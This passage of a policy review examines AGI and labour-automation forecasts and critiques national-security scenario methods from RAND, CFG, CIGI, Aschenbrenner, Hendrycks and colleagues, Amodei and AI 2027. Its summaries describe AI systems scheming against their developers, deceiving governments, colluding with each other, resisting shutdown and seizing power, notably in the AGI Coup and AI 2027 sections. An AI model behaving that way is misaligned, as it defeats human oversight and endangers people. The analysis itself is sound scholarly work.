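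The data count against any scenario in which the economy is already well on the way to full labour automation, or in which output jumps as soon as AI becomes better at a task. They do not refute the premise of full labour automation itself. The machines it assumes do not exist, so firms could not have adopted them, and a survey about today's chatbots cannot show what firms would do with an AI that replaced an employee completely.

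### When do specialists expect it?

Security writers who cite the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues tend to quote its forecast for when AI could perform every task (2047) but omit its forecast for when every occupation could be automated (2116).

Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than sixty years, so the 69-year gap is not a fluke of one survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 results, which put a 50% chance of full automation 122 years away.

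Besides possible misreadings of the definition, Grace and colleagues point to differences in how they asked the two questions. Respondents asked when all occupations would be automated had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be, and had named a job likely to be among the last. Thinking about a surgeon's job may make full automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks" in general. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

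Even within the question about tasks, the forecast depended on how respondents were asked. Those asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50 per cent gave an average of 2040, 17 years ahead. Those asked for the chance by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, gave answers that implied 2057, 34 years ahead. Neither 2047 nor 2116 is reliable enough for a government to plan around, and quoting 2047 alone hides how much the forecasts depend on the way the question is asked.

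In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a narrower question, about when AGI would exist. To qualify, a system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a proven record of accurate predictions, expected it in 2047.

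People often overlook that the 2050 estimate is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. An 80 per cent chance of AGI by 2100, with half of that chance falling before 2050, gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. This milestone is also easier to reach than full labour automation, because it leaves out physical work and up to a tenth of the intellectual tasks in each job. An AI system can also meet it while costing five times as much as the person it could replace, so a country could have this kind of AGI and still find it cheaper to employ people.

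### What would faster progress do to the economy?

Karger and colleagues separated forecasts about AI from forecasts about its effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to consider scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems "surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks" and do them as cheaply and reliably as people. Economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average.

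Even then, the median economist expected the economy to grow by only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, compared with 2.5 per cent in their overall forecast. The AI experts expected growth of 5.3 per cent. No group's median was close to the 30 per cent a year that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. The economists also expected 55 per cent of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, down from 62.6 per cent in 2025, and attributed about half of that fall, or ten million jobs, to AI.

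Economists disagree about growth in 2030 mainly because they expect a given level of AI to affect the economy differently. Karger and colleagues divided up the spread in economists' forecasts and found that most of it reflected each economist's own uncertainty, while 5.1 per cent came from differences between the AI scenarios. Of the part that came from economists disagreeing with one another, about 98 per cent was due to differing views of AI's economic effects and 2 per cent to differing views of how capable AI would become. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues had roughly attributed the dispute between economists and AI researchers to economists' doubts that AI will improve much, but the results from Karger and colleagues suggest that such doubts explain little of the disagreement among economists.

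If that is right, better AI alone will not settle the argument. But the result has weaknesses, some of which Karger and colleagues acknowledge. Two economists could both accept the rapid scenario and imagine quite different machines, so some of their disagreement may still be about AI. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept the answers close to them. And in the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all, so an economist could consistently expect 3.5 per cent growth there and far more under full automation.

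In a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues show how much depends on adoption. Jones also made the argument about weak links discussed in the previous section. The researchers chose their three scenarios to span the range of published predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
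| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Yearly growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Employment in office and professional work since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Wages in other work, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The extreme scenario requires that, by 2030, AI can help with half of the economy's tasks and people use it 60 per cent of the time when those tasks come up, compared with about 10 per cent in mid-2026. Karger and colleagues told their respondents that the rapid scenario described capabilities and that adoption might lag behind. That probably explains much of the difference between 15 per cent growth in one paper and about 3 per cent for the same year in the other.

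All three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 figures and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the weak employment effects so far are to be expected even in the extreme scenario. Korinek, Jones and colleagues conclude that it is too early to rule out any of the three. Judging by their model, the things to watch are how many tasks AI can do, how often firms use it for those tasks, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs.

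Even the extreme scenario is far from full labour automation, since people still do 70 per cent of the economy's tasks without AI. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is why electricians' and builders' wages end up a third higher than they would have been without AI. Displaced office workers are slow to move into these trades, and demand for the trades' work rises as the economy grows richer. If robots could do the same work for less, employers would have no reason to pay those wages.

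## How do national-security analysts build these scenarios?

National-security analysts often assume that AGI arrives and rarely try to work out when machines will be able to do every job. Many then choose a few things that could go differently, such as how many countries have AGI, and write a story for each combination. Few of these stories depend on full labour automation. In most, the same side would win if AI did much of the intellectual work and people still did the rest.

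### RAND's eight futures

RAND's July 2025 report on the rise and fall of nations is a useful example because it explains its method. In *AI and Geopolitics*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) asked how AI in general could raise or reduce the power of nations. In the 2025 report, Pavel and colleagues ask the same about AGI.

Pavel and colleagues borrowed from assumption-based planning, a method that RAND published in 1993, but applied it to imagined futures instead of plans. In the original method, a planner lists the assumptions a plan depends on, asks which could fail, and chooses signposts, events that would give early warning of a failure. For example, a navy that plans to double its fleet by using robot welders might assume that the robots can work inside a cramped tank. A failed trial at a single shipyard would be a signpost.

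The analysts started with the academic literature, in which they found little theory, and with statements from industry, technologists and journalists. They then drafted several futures, preferring those with the largest consequences to those that seemed most likely. They tested the drafts in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers, and revised the drafts in response.

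The interviewees saw five draft scenarios. In two, people kept AGI under control, either by developing it under strict rules, which brought a new age of scientific discovery, or by stopping its development. In the other three they failed, and power passed to AGI itself, to a single country or alliance, or to groups other than states. The interviewers asked which scenario was most likely, which was preferable and what was missing. Pavel and colleagues summarise the main themes of the answers but do not say how many interviewees thought each scenario likely. None of the scripted questions was about work or the economy, although interviewees brought up job losses themselves.

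Pavel and colleagues built their scenarios from a grid. The first axis is how many companies or countries would be able to build AGI, which interviewees often mentioned. The second is who ends up with more power. With two options on the first axis and four on the second, the grid gives eight scenarios.

| | The United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
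| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI. The United States and its allies pull ahead because they restrict their rivals' access to chips and adopt AGI faster. Work becomes much more productive, with some disruption at first, but the scenario does not require people to stop working.

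In the Cold War 2 scenario, the United States and China are the only serious competitors because AGI remains expensive. Each fails to stop the other from developing it, and they end up with roughly equal systems. This counts as a gain for China because the United States no longer has a clear economic and military lead. AGI transforms both societies, but the scenario includes no details about jobs.

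In the Wild Frontier scenario, AGI is cheap or spreads through theft and open release. Companies, criminals and political radicals obtain it, and both superpowers lose power as they use up their resources dealing with these groups. Companies that rapidly automate labour are one of several sources of disruption.

The Corked Bottle scenario begins with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. Governments sign a treaty to restrict AGI, but the United States and China secretly continue developing it at a slower pace, so nobody wins outright. The scenario involves work only indirectly, as each side watches for a change in the other's economic growth that might reveal cheating.

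In the New '90s scenario, AI is much better at finding weaknesses in computer systems than at fixing them, so the American government takes direct control of AI development. Other countries fall more than a year behind in building AGI and years behind in using it. The American economy grows enormously, and policymakers manage the social disruption. The scenario leaves open how many people still have jobs.

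Authoritarian Advantage describes the effects on work in the most detail. China adopts AGI throughout society faster than anyone else, and its robots replace low-skilled workers while automated surveillance limits dissent. In the United States, automation causes high unemployment and unrest, and the government withdraws from world affairs to deal with problems at home.

No country wins in the AGI Coup. Companies and armed forces rush AI systems into important jobs, including chip design and AI research. The systems start cooperating to pursue their own goals, and by the time people notice, they depend on the systems too much to switch them off.

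In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that the American lead in AI will leave it permanently weaker and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. The grid places this future under halted development, but the account ends with the threat of war, without describing how development stops or mentioning jobs.

### Which futures need machines to do all the work?

None of the eight scenarios requires full automation outright. Pavel and colleagues define AGI in terms of intellectual tasks and treat labour-market effects as an extra variable, included where they seem important. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, introduce RAND's wider programme with a broader possibility, that AI could match or exceed people in nearly all economically and militarily significant domains.

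Half of the futures could end the same way even if most people kept their jobs. Cheap AI that is very good at hacking could cause much of the chaos in the Wild Frontier, and a single bad accident could lead to the treaty in the Corked Bottle. Cold War 2 requires only that the two superpowers have similar AI. Mushroom Cloud Computing requires even less, since Pavel and colleagues point out that countries could fight over what they believe AGI will do, even if they are wrong.

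In the two futures that favour the United States, automation affects the size of the victory more than who wins. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so as long as shipyards need workers, better American research might improve ship designs without increasing the number of ships built. Full automation would remove that labour constraint.

Full automation would weaken part of the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, in which the United States brings manufacturing home to avoid depending on China and the higher cost of production slows its growth. If machines could do every job for less than people, wages would no longer make American factories expensive. The scenario makes most sense if automation has caused mass unemployment but has not made labour costs irrelevant.

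The AGI Coup scenario depends most on full automation, at least if the AI systems are to stay in power. They could take over computer networks through intellectual work alone, but they would still need electricity, repairs and new chips, and any people doing that work could refuse to continue. Pavel and colleagues deliberately leave open how a coup would happen, so they do not discuss this dependence on human labour.

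### Why the eight futures are not equally likely

The eight futures in the grid are not necessarily equally likely, even though equal boxes can suggest that they are. If they were, the two that favour the United States would give it a 25 per cent chance of victory. Pavel and colleagues also considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain on the rest of the world, but merged it into the first two. Keeping it separate would have made ten boxes and, on the same assumption, cut the American chance to 20 per cent simply because there were more boxes.

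The grid also leaves out many possible outcomes, including those in which AGI proves impossible or arrives but changes the balance of power only slightly. Pavel and colleagues were looking for extreme outcomes, so the probabilities of their eight futures may add up to well under 100 per cent.

Readers also can't find the chance of each box by multiplying the chance of its row by the chance of its column, because the axes are not independent, as Pavel and colleagues acknowledge. If AGI becomes cheaper to build, for instance, more actors can build it and the United States will find it harder to dominate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40 per cent chance of a single leader, and that the United States gains half the time under a single leader and a quarter of the time in a close race. The chance of the New '90s is then 20 per cent (0.4 × 0.5). The United States gains in 35 per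 cent of cases overall, so treating the axes as independent would give only 14 per cent (0.4 × 0.35).

Every detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, though it may also make it more convincing. The New '90s assumes, among other things, that AI favours attackers, that the United States can lead without much help from other countries, that it can keep AGI away from hostile states, that AGI does what its developers intend, and that AGI does not undermine the government's legitimacy. If each assumption independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be 17 per cent.

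A more serious limitation is that the grid cannot show who would win, because the winner is one of its axes. Pavel and colleagues fixed the outcome of each box, then worked out how the world might get there. They conclude that the degree of centralisation is "perhaps the most crucial factor" in AGI development. But the grid doesn't support this conclusion, because each outcome appears once with a single leader and once with a close race. The boxes are also loosely sorted. Cold War 2 counts as decentralised although it has only two competitors, and the AGI Coup counts as centralised although it begins with several companies racing each other.

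The evidence that centralisation matters comes mainly from the interviews. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they spoke mostly to AI experts, so the scenarios may emphasise technical matters and reflect the experts' blind spots. People who build ships or insure factories might have said more about what slows adoption.

The method is better at finding the assumptions on which an outcome depends. The United States fails to keep AGI to itself in both the Wild Frontier and Cold War 2, but AGI is cheap in the first and expensive in the second. This difference largely decides whether power spreads to many small groups or stays with two governments, so a government could learn a lot by tracking what it costs to build the best systems. Pavel and colleagues rarely name such measurements, although signposts are part of the method they borrowed. The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of AI use would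 be an obvious way to track their assumption that American firms adopt AGI rapidly.

### Crisis games

RAND also runs tabletop games, in which people play officials facing a scripted crisis. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain that AGI could have very large effects that are hard to foresee, so they expect the American government to make much of its policy in response to crises instead of in advance. A game can show what officials would want to have ready for such a crisis.

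Each of these "Day After AGI" games has two turns, lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Between ten and sixteen people take part, often playing senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. An expert briefs them on the crisis, and they discuss the options and recommend a course of action. In the second turn, they receive new information. Note-takers record the discussion, and the researchers use these notes to list the questions players tried to answer, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans they wished had already been written.

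Girven, who works on the series at RAND, reports 52 runs of nine crises in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. The crises include economic disruption, cyberattacks and AI agents that escape control. The series has continued since then. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

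*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a game about a race to AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company asks for direct government support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company says amounts to AGI.

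Players had to decide whether to believe these claims and wanted the government to be able to check them quickly. They also debated what was holding American companies back. Many recommended investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players' recommendations depended heavily on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed that the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

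Assuming full labour automation could affect policy. An official who takes AGI to mean machines that will soon run whole industries may think there are only weeks to respond, while another who imagines very capable office software may think there are years. They could recommend opposite policies after the same briefing without noticing that they disagree about what the technology can do.

The games provide no evidence about which official is right, because the designers and players decide what AGI can do. They show what players ask for, but not whether it would work. For example, nobody can learn from six discussions whether classified data would speed up an AI laboratory. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once they have enough runs of each crisis. They could also test the effect of the assumption directly by telling half the groups that AGI can do all work and the other half that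 it can do only work at a computer. If both halves recommended similar policies, the assumption would matter less than it seems to.

### Starting with more variables

Some analysts avoid the limits of a two-axis grid by combining many more variables. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did this between August 2024 and April 2025. CFG listed 25 developments that could affect decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It defined each as something that either happens or doesn't. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can at least triple its speed, and a developer counts as a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

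Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers (2⁹). CFG discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future. Researchers then wrote a year-by-year story for each, and twenty experts from outside the AI industry commented on the drafts. CFG had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict, but added a second ending after experts suggested that the race could become a long stalemate.

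Analysts who start with every combination must give a reason for each future they leave out. CFG, for example, rules out an AI arms race between the two governments unless AI can automate AI research, which removes 128 of the 512 combinations. But governments can race because of a mistaken belief, much as China acts on its fears about AGI in RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing.

Another CFG rule applies to futures without an international agreement. It removes those in which there is a clear front-runner and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The rule was meant to remove a contradiction, but an American developer that is behind its Chinese rival is also less than a year ahead of it. Taken literally, the rule therefore excludes a clear Chinese lead, one of the possibilities that an American or European government might most want to examine. CFG does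 not discuss this side effect.

CFG also left out job loss, which it defined as AI raising American unemployment by at least five percentage points. It reasoned that job loss depends largely on how well AI systems can work on their own. Evidence from 2026 casts some doubt on this, since AI has become much more capable while nearly all businesses report no effect on employment. By treating job loss as a consequence of capability, CFG made it harder to find futures in which AI could replace most workers but firms were slow to use it.

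CFG's *The future of AI* presents the results as five scenarios with two endings each. In the Plateau scenario, AI runs into technical limits and remains useful mainly for narrow tasks. In Big AI, agents can complete long projects but still need human supervision. CFG doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, but these two let readers see what could happen to international politics without full automation.

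Silicon Blackmail, one of the endings to Big AI, shows that AI could still give a country great power over others. Five American companies dominate the world's AI services. American growth rises by only one percentage point, and although unemployment increases, most people still work. European firms depend so heavily on American AI that the five companies can threaten to cripple Europe's economy by withdrawing their services. Europe refuses to give in, and the companies begin to suspend them.

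The arms-race scenario does not require full automation either. By mid-2028, AI writes most of the software in the US government project, but people still manage the work. China's leaders fear that the United States will soon have superhuman AI and an unassailable military advantage. When the United States rejects a pause on military AI, China invades Taiwan in one of the two endings.

Licensed Utopia, an ending to the Diplomacy scenario, goes further towards replacing workers. World growth eventually reaches 7 per cent a year, and governments that license the most advanced AI shift their spending from retraining workers to redistributing wealth. The main political result is an international treaty, which follows from an earlier AI accident and could have come about with far less automation.

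The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, used fewer variables. In March 2025, CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, gathered about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa for a day. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five possible rates of AI progress by 2030 with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. From the 30 resulting combinations, they chose five they considered challenging, neglected or important for security.

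The participants received the scenarios in a background paper before they met. The workshop could therefore show what officials found worrying or had not prepared for, but it did not independently test whether the scenarios were plausible. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think people are highly unlikely to be able to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They included two scenarios in which people do control it, because some companies and policymakers hope this will happen.

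In the Hypercompetition scenario, at least two rivals control superintelligent systems, and machines could completely displace both mental and physical work. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include physical work by assuming that a superintelligence could develop robots or another way to act in the world. They mostly leave out how quickly firms and governments adopt AI, so they present full labour automation as a possible result of superintelligence without explaining it step by step. The rivals would still be in danger of war if people did much of the physical work, because that danger comes from rapid changes in military power and the risk of miscalculation.

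Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out scenarios in which AI stays at roughly human level. They argue that a developer with AGI could run many fast copies of it and would soon reach superintelligence. But factories, power stations and robots would take longer to build than software takes to copy. The exercise therefore skips a period in which machines could design a warship but people still had to build it.

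Their Precarious Precipice scenario comes closer to that period, though AI has not quite reached AGI. By 2030, AI agents do many computer-based jobs, millions of humanoid robots work in factories and elsewhere, and some occupations suffer massive job losses. Countries that are quick to adopt AI overtake others economically and perhaps militarily, but those that adopt it too quickly risk failures in critical systems and a gradual loss of human control. Because rivals face the same pressure, a single country may be unable to slow down safely without an international agreement.

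## Who wins in the best-known scenarios from the AI field, and how?

In some of the best-known scenarios from AI researchers and company leaders, the United States comes out ahead. In others no country does, and in one, AI systems kill almost everyone. Most of these researchers and leaders expect machines to do nearly all the work eventually, but in several scenarios the contest between states ends before then, while people are still building the factories. The winner depends largely on whether a country gains more from having better AI or from being able to build more machines.

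### Automating research first

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that the United States had to reach it before China. He had worked on safety at OpenAI and now runs an investment firm focused on AGI.

The forecast extends the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner estimated that over those four years, OpenAI's models went from the ability of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Each year, developers used about 3.2 times as much compute, and better algorithms made each unit of compute about 3.2 times as productive, for a combined tenfold gain. Four more years at that rate would give a 10,000-fold gain. Aschenbrenner expected this to produce another jump of similar size, resulting in an AI that could do an AI researcher's job.

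Millions of copies of that AI would then take over AI research. Aschenbrenner thinks they could make a decade's worth of ordinary improvement in algorithms, a gain of about 100,000 times, in a year or less, and that this would produce superintelligence.

In this scenario, people still work in factories after superintelligence arrives, directed by AI systems until robots replace them. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. A country could have such a lead while most of its factories still employed people.

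Aschenbrenner thinks China could still win by stealing the algorithms and building power stations faster. China has added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. The essay therefore calls for much tighter security at the AI companies, and predicts that the American government will bring them into a national project by 2027 or 2028. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later critique, contrasts this prediction with Aschenbrenner's professed faith in private enterprise.

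The weakest step is from automated researchers to superintelligence within a year. AI research requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Aschenbrenner recognises this limit but expects automated researchers to choose their experiments better. If they can't, a million extra researchers will mostly wait for the same computers. The AGI forecast still has a year left to come true, though Binder judged in August 2026 that AI systems were not close to AGI.

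### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a national project of this kind would provoke an attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They point out that satellites could easily spot a giant American data centre in the desert, and that many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. China would have reason to stop the project because a superintelligence would endanger everyone if the Americans lost control of it, and would leave China at their mercy if they didn't.

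Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power deters the others from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to disable their projects. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. They might then corrupt its training data or coerce an insider into doing so, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If covert methods failed, the attacker could hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre.

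Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists and want governments to make it safer by telling each other what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs chatbots. If the standoff holds, no country wins outright. Superintelligence comes later, through slow research under international supervision, and countries share the benefits.

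Hendrycks and colleagues say that wealth and population used to underpin a state's power, and that AI changes this by "effectively turning capital into labor". A country's strength would then depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it on. But they never describe human work ceasing to matter, and they leave open how far automation will go. If bottlenecks such as the legal requirements for building a factory remain, people with scarce skills could capture most of the gains. They also warn that a superintelligence might design a missile defence that a country lacks the industry to build quickly. Deterrence doesn't depend on settling these questions, because the fear of a new weapon is enough to make a rival act.

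*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the proposal would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that protecting a project is impractical. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the project open to insiders and hackers. But AI could change the balance between attack and defence in computer security, and nobody knows in which direction.

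Timing is another difficulty, because a rival has to notice that AI research has sped up, decide that the danger justifies an attack, and carry it out before the leader has superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, could fit a decade of progress into a year even if they made research only ten times faster overall. In the next scenario, four months pass between the first superhuman AI researcher and full superintelligence.

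### A robot economy and a secret bargain

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario with two endings. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In the summer of 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has 20 per cent of the world's AI compute. American companies, including OpenBrain, have 70 per cent in total, and China has 10 per cent, almost all of it used by a single developer, DeepCent. China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models but is still two months behind. Its AI makes research ten times faster, compared with 25 times for OpenBrain's.

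In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any person and thinks 50 times as fast. Together the copies do as much thinking as 15 million people, but they make progress only about 50 times faster because they run short of chips for experiments. OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

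In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning. Agent-5 gives such good advice that officials come to depend on it. *AI 2027* names December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could have kept control.

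The robot economy follows in 2028, when both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual regulations do not apply. At first, people build the factories, following detailed instructions that Agent-5 sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month.

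Each country's AI persuades its own government that the other country is building terrible weapons. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves the two AIs' goals, though the governments believe it will serve both nations. By late 2029 people realise they are obsolete. Some keep up the routines of their old jobs, others live on a generous basic income, and a few niche industries still sell things to the robots. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

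In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee slows down and replaces Agent-4 with systems whose reasoning people can read. The pause narrows OpenBrain's lead, so the president makes the other American companies sell OpenBrain most of their compute. This gives OpenBrain half of the world's AI compute, five times as much as DeepCent. The American AI becomes superintelligent by April 2028.

That July the Chinese AI secretly admits to the American AI that it does not care about China and offers to betray the country. The two divide the resources of outer space according to their strength, so the American side gets most of them. They also design a treaty that appears to give both governments nearly everything they want. The American AI tells the White House the truth about the deal, while the Chinese AI deceives Beijing. Around 2030, AI systems help protesters overthrow the Chinese Communist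 Party, and countries join a world government under obvious American control. Within the United States, power may still belong to the small committee that controls the AI.

People are still working when the two AIs strike this bargain. Two months earlier, the new robots could do some jobs, but there were too few to replace everyone, and the Pentagon had first claim on them. In *AI 2027*, human work stops mattering in 2029, when people see that AI and robots will do almost everything within a few years. By then, the United States has already won, thanks to its chips. In the race ending, too, the AI has control long before it has enough robots to survive without people.

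Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the United States builds about a million cars a month, and estimate that converting a tenth of its car factories could yield 100,000 robots a month. They think a fully automated robot economy would double in about a year, or faster while it could still trade with people. If production starts 2029 at a million robots a month and doubles over the year, the factories make about 17 million robots by the end of December. Running around the clock at human speed, those robots would work as many hours as 72 million full-time workers, which is less than half of the American labour force. People could therefore be obsolete by late 2029 only if production grew much faster or each robot did the work of many people.

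One of their arguments for such rapid growth is that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory cannot make another car factory, because it buys its presses, chips, steel and electricity from suppliers that would also have to grow. In Binder's model, which is also optimistic about robots, electricity generation takes about four years to double.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) that a shortage of compute could slow AI research, while regulation and the time needed to build factories could slow automation. *AI 2027* mainly disputes the first limit. Alexander argues that cleverer researchers use compute more efficiently, and that about half of the growth in AI's capabilities since 2020 came from better algorithms. But researchers found those algorithms while their supply of compute was growing rapidly,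 so this history does not show how much they could have found with a fixed number of chips. The scenario relies on that kind of progress during the few months in which its AI becomes superintelligent.

Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could automate coding was at one point late 2029, but the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario, brought it forward in 2026. In an interview that summer, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as the median date for full automation of AI research, a little over a year after the scenario's date of August 2027.

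### A country of geniuses without bodies

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer and can work alone for weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment, and might design new ones.

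Under this definition, AI could do every desk job but not yet physical work such as welding a ship. Amodei expects this difference to matter only for a while. He describes AI as a general substitute for human labour and warns that physical work may not protect people much, because powerful AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them. He comes no closer than this to describing a point at which human work stops mattering, and his warnings about international politics do not depend on reaching it. A government could use millions of AI analysts, hackers and weapons designers against its rivals while its own people still did the physical work.

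Amodei names no winner. In his essay, he warns of several dangers, including autocracies that use AI to dominate other countries. He urges democracies to stay ahead, above all by refusing to sell advanced chips to China. Compute is therefore the decisive resource, as in *AI 2027*.

In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, but could also take much longer. His earliest date is now about a year later than it was.

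Forecasts from Amodei's own company, Anthropic, suggest a slower effect on work. Even in the extreme scenario by Korinek, Jones and colleagues at its research institute, AI does just under half of today's cognitive work by 2030. If millions of AI geniuses were available from 2027, that would mean employers were still leaving much of their ability unused three years later. Karger and colleagues cite a prediction by Amodei that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years. That is far above what most economists expect, but it is a long way from full labour automation, because at least four-fifths of the labour force would still have work.

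A more fundamental criticism is that Amodei's company, Anthropic, builds the technology the essay warns about and would benefit if governments decided that democracies must stay ahead. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suspect that the heads of the leading companies, including Amodei, understand the danger and continue because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals. They think a company that did manage to control superintelligence would give a handful of people more power than anyone should have.

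### A ten-year delay

*AI 2040* comes from the same group as *AI 2027* but has a different purpose. It recommends a course of action called Plan A and describes what the group thinks would happen if governments followed it. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that, according to the AI Futures Project, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen told Axios for *First look* (2026) that a transition that might otherwise take one year should take perhaps a decade.

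The deal has three main parts. The governments limit how fast AI may improve, so that safety researchers have time to understand each system before anyone builds a stronger one. All AI research becomes public, so other governments can see what each developer is doing and dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the leaders. Finally, the countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each accepts that the others could destroy its chips. A government that broke the deal would therefore risk losing the data centres it needed to benefit from breaking it.

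Plan A combines a treaty with a threat like the one behind MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues rejected a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could check whether others were complying. Plan A tries to meet both objections by opening the research to inspection and making sure that anyone who cheats has something to lose.

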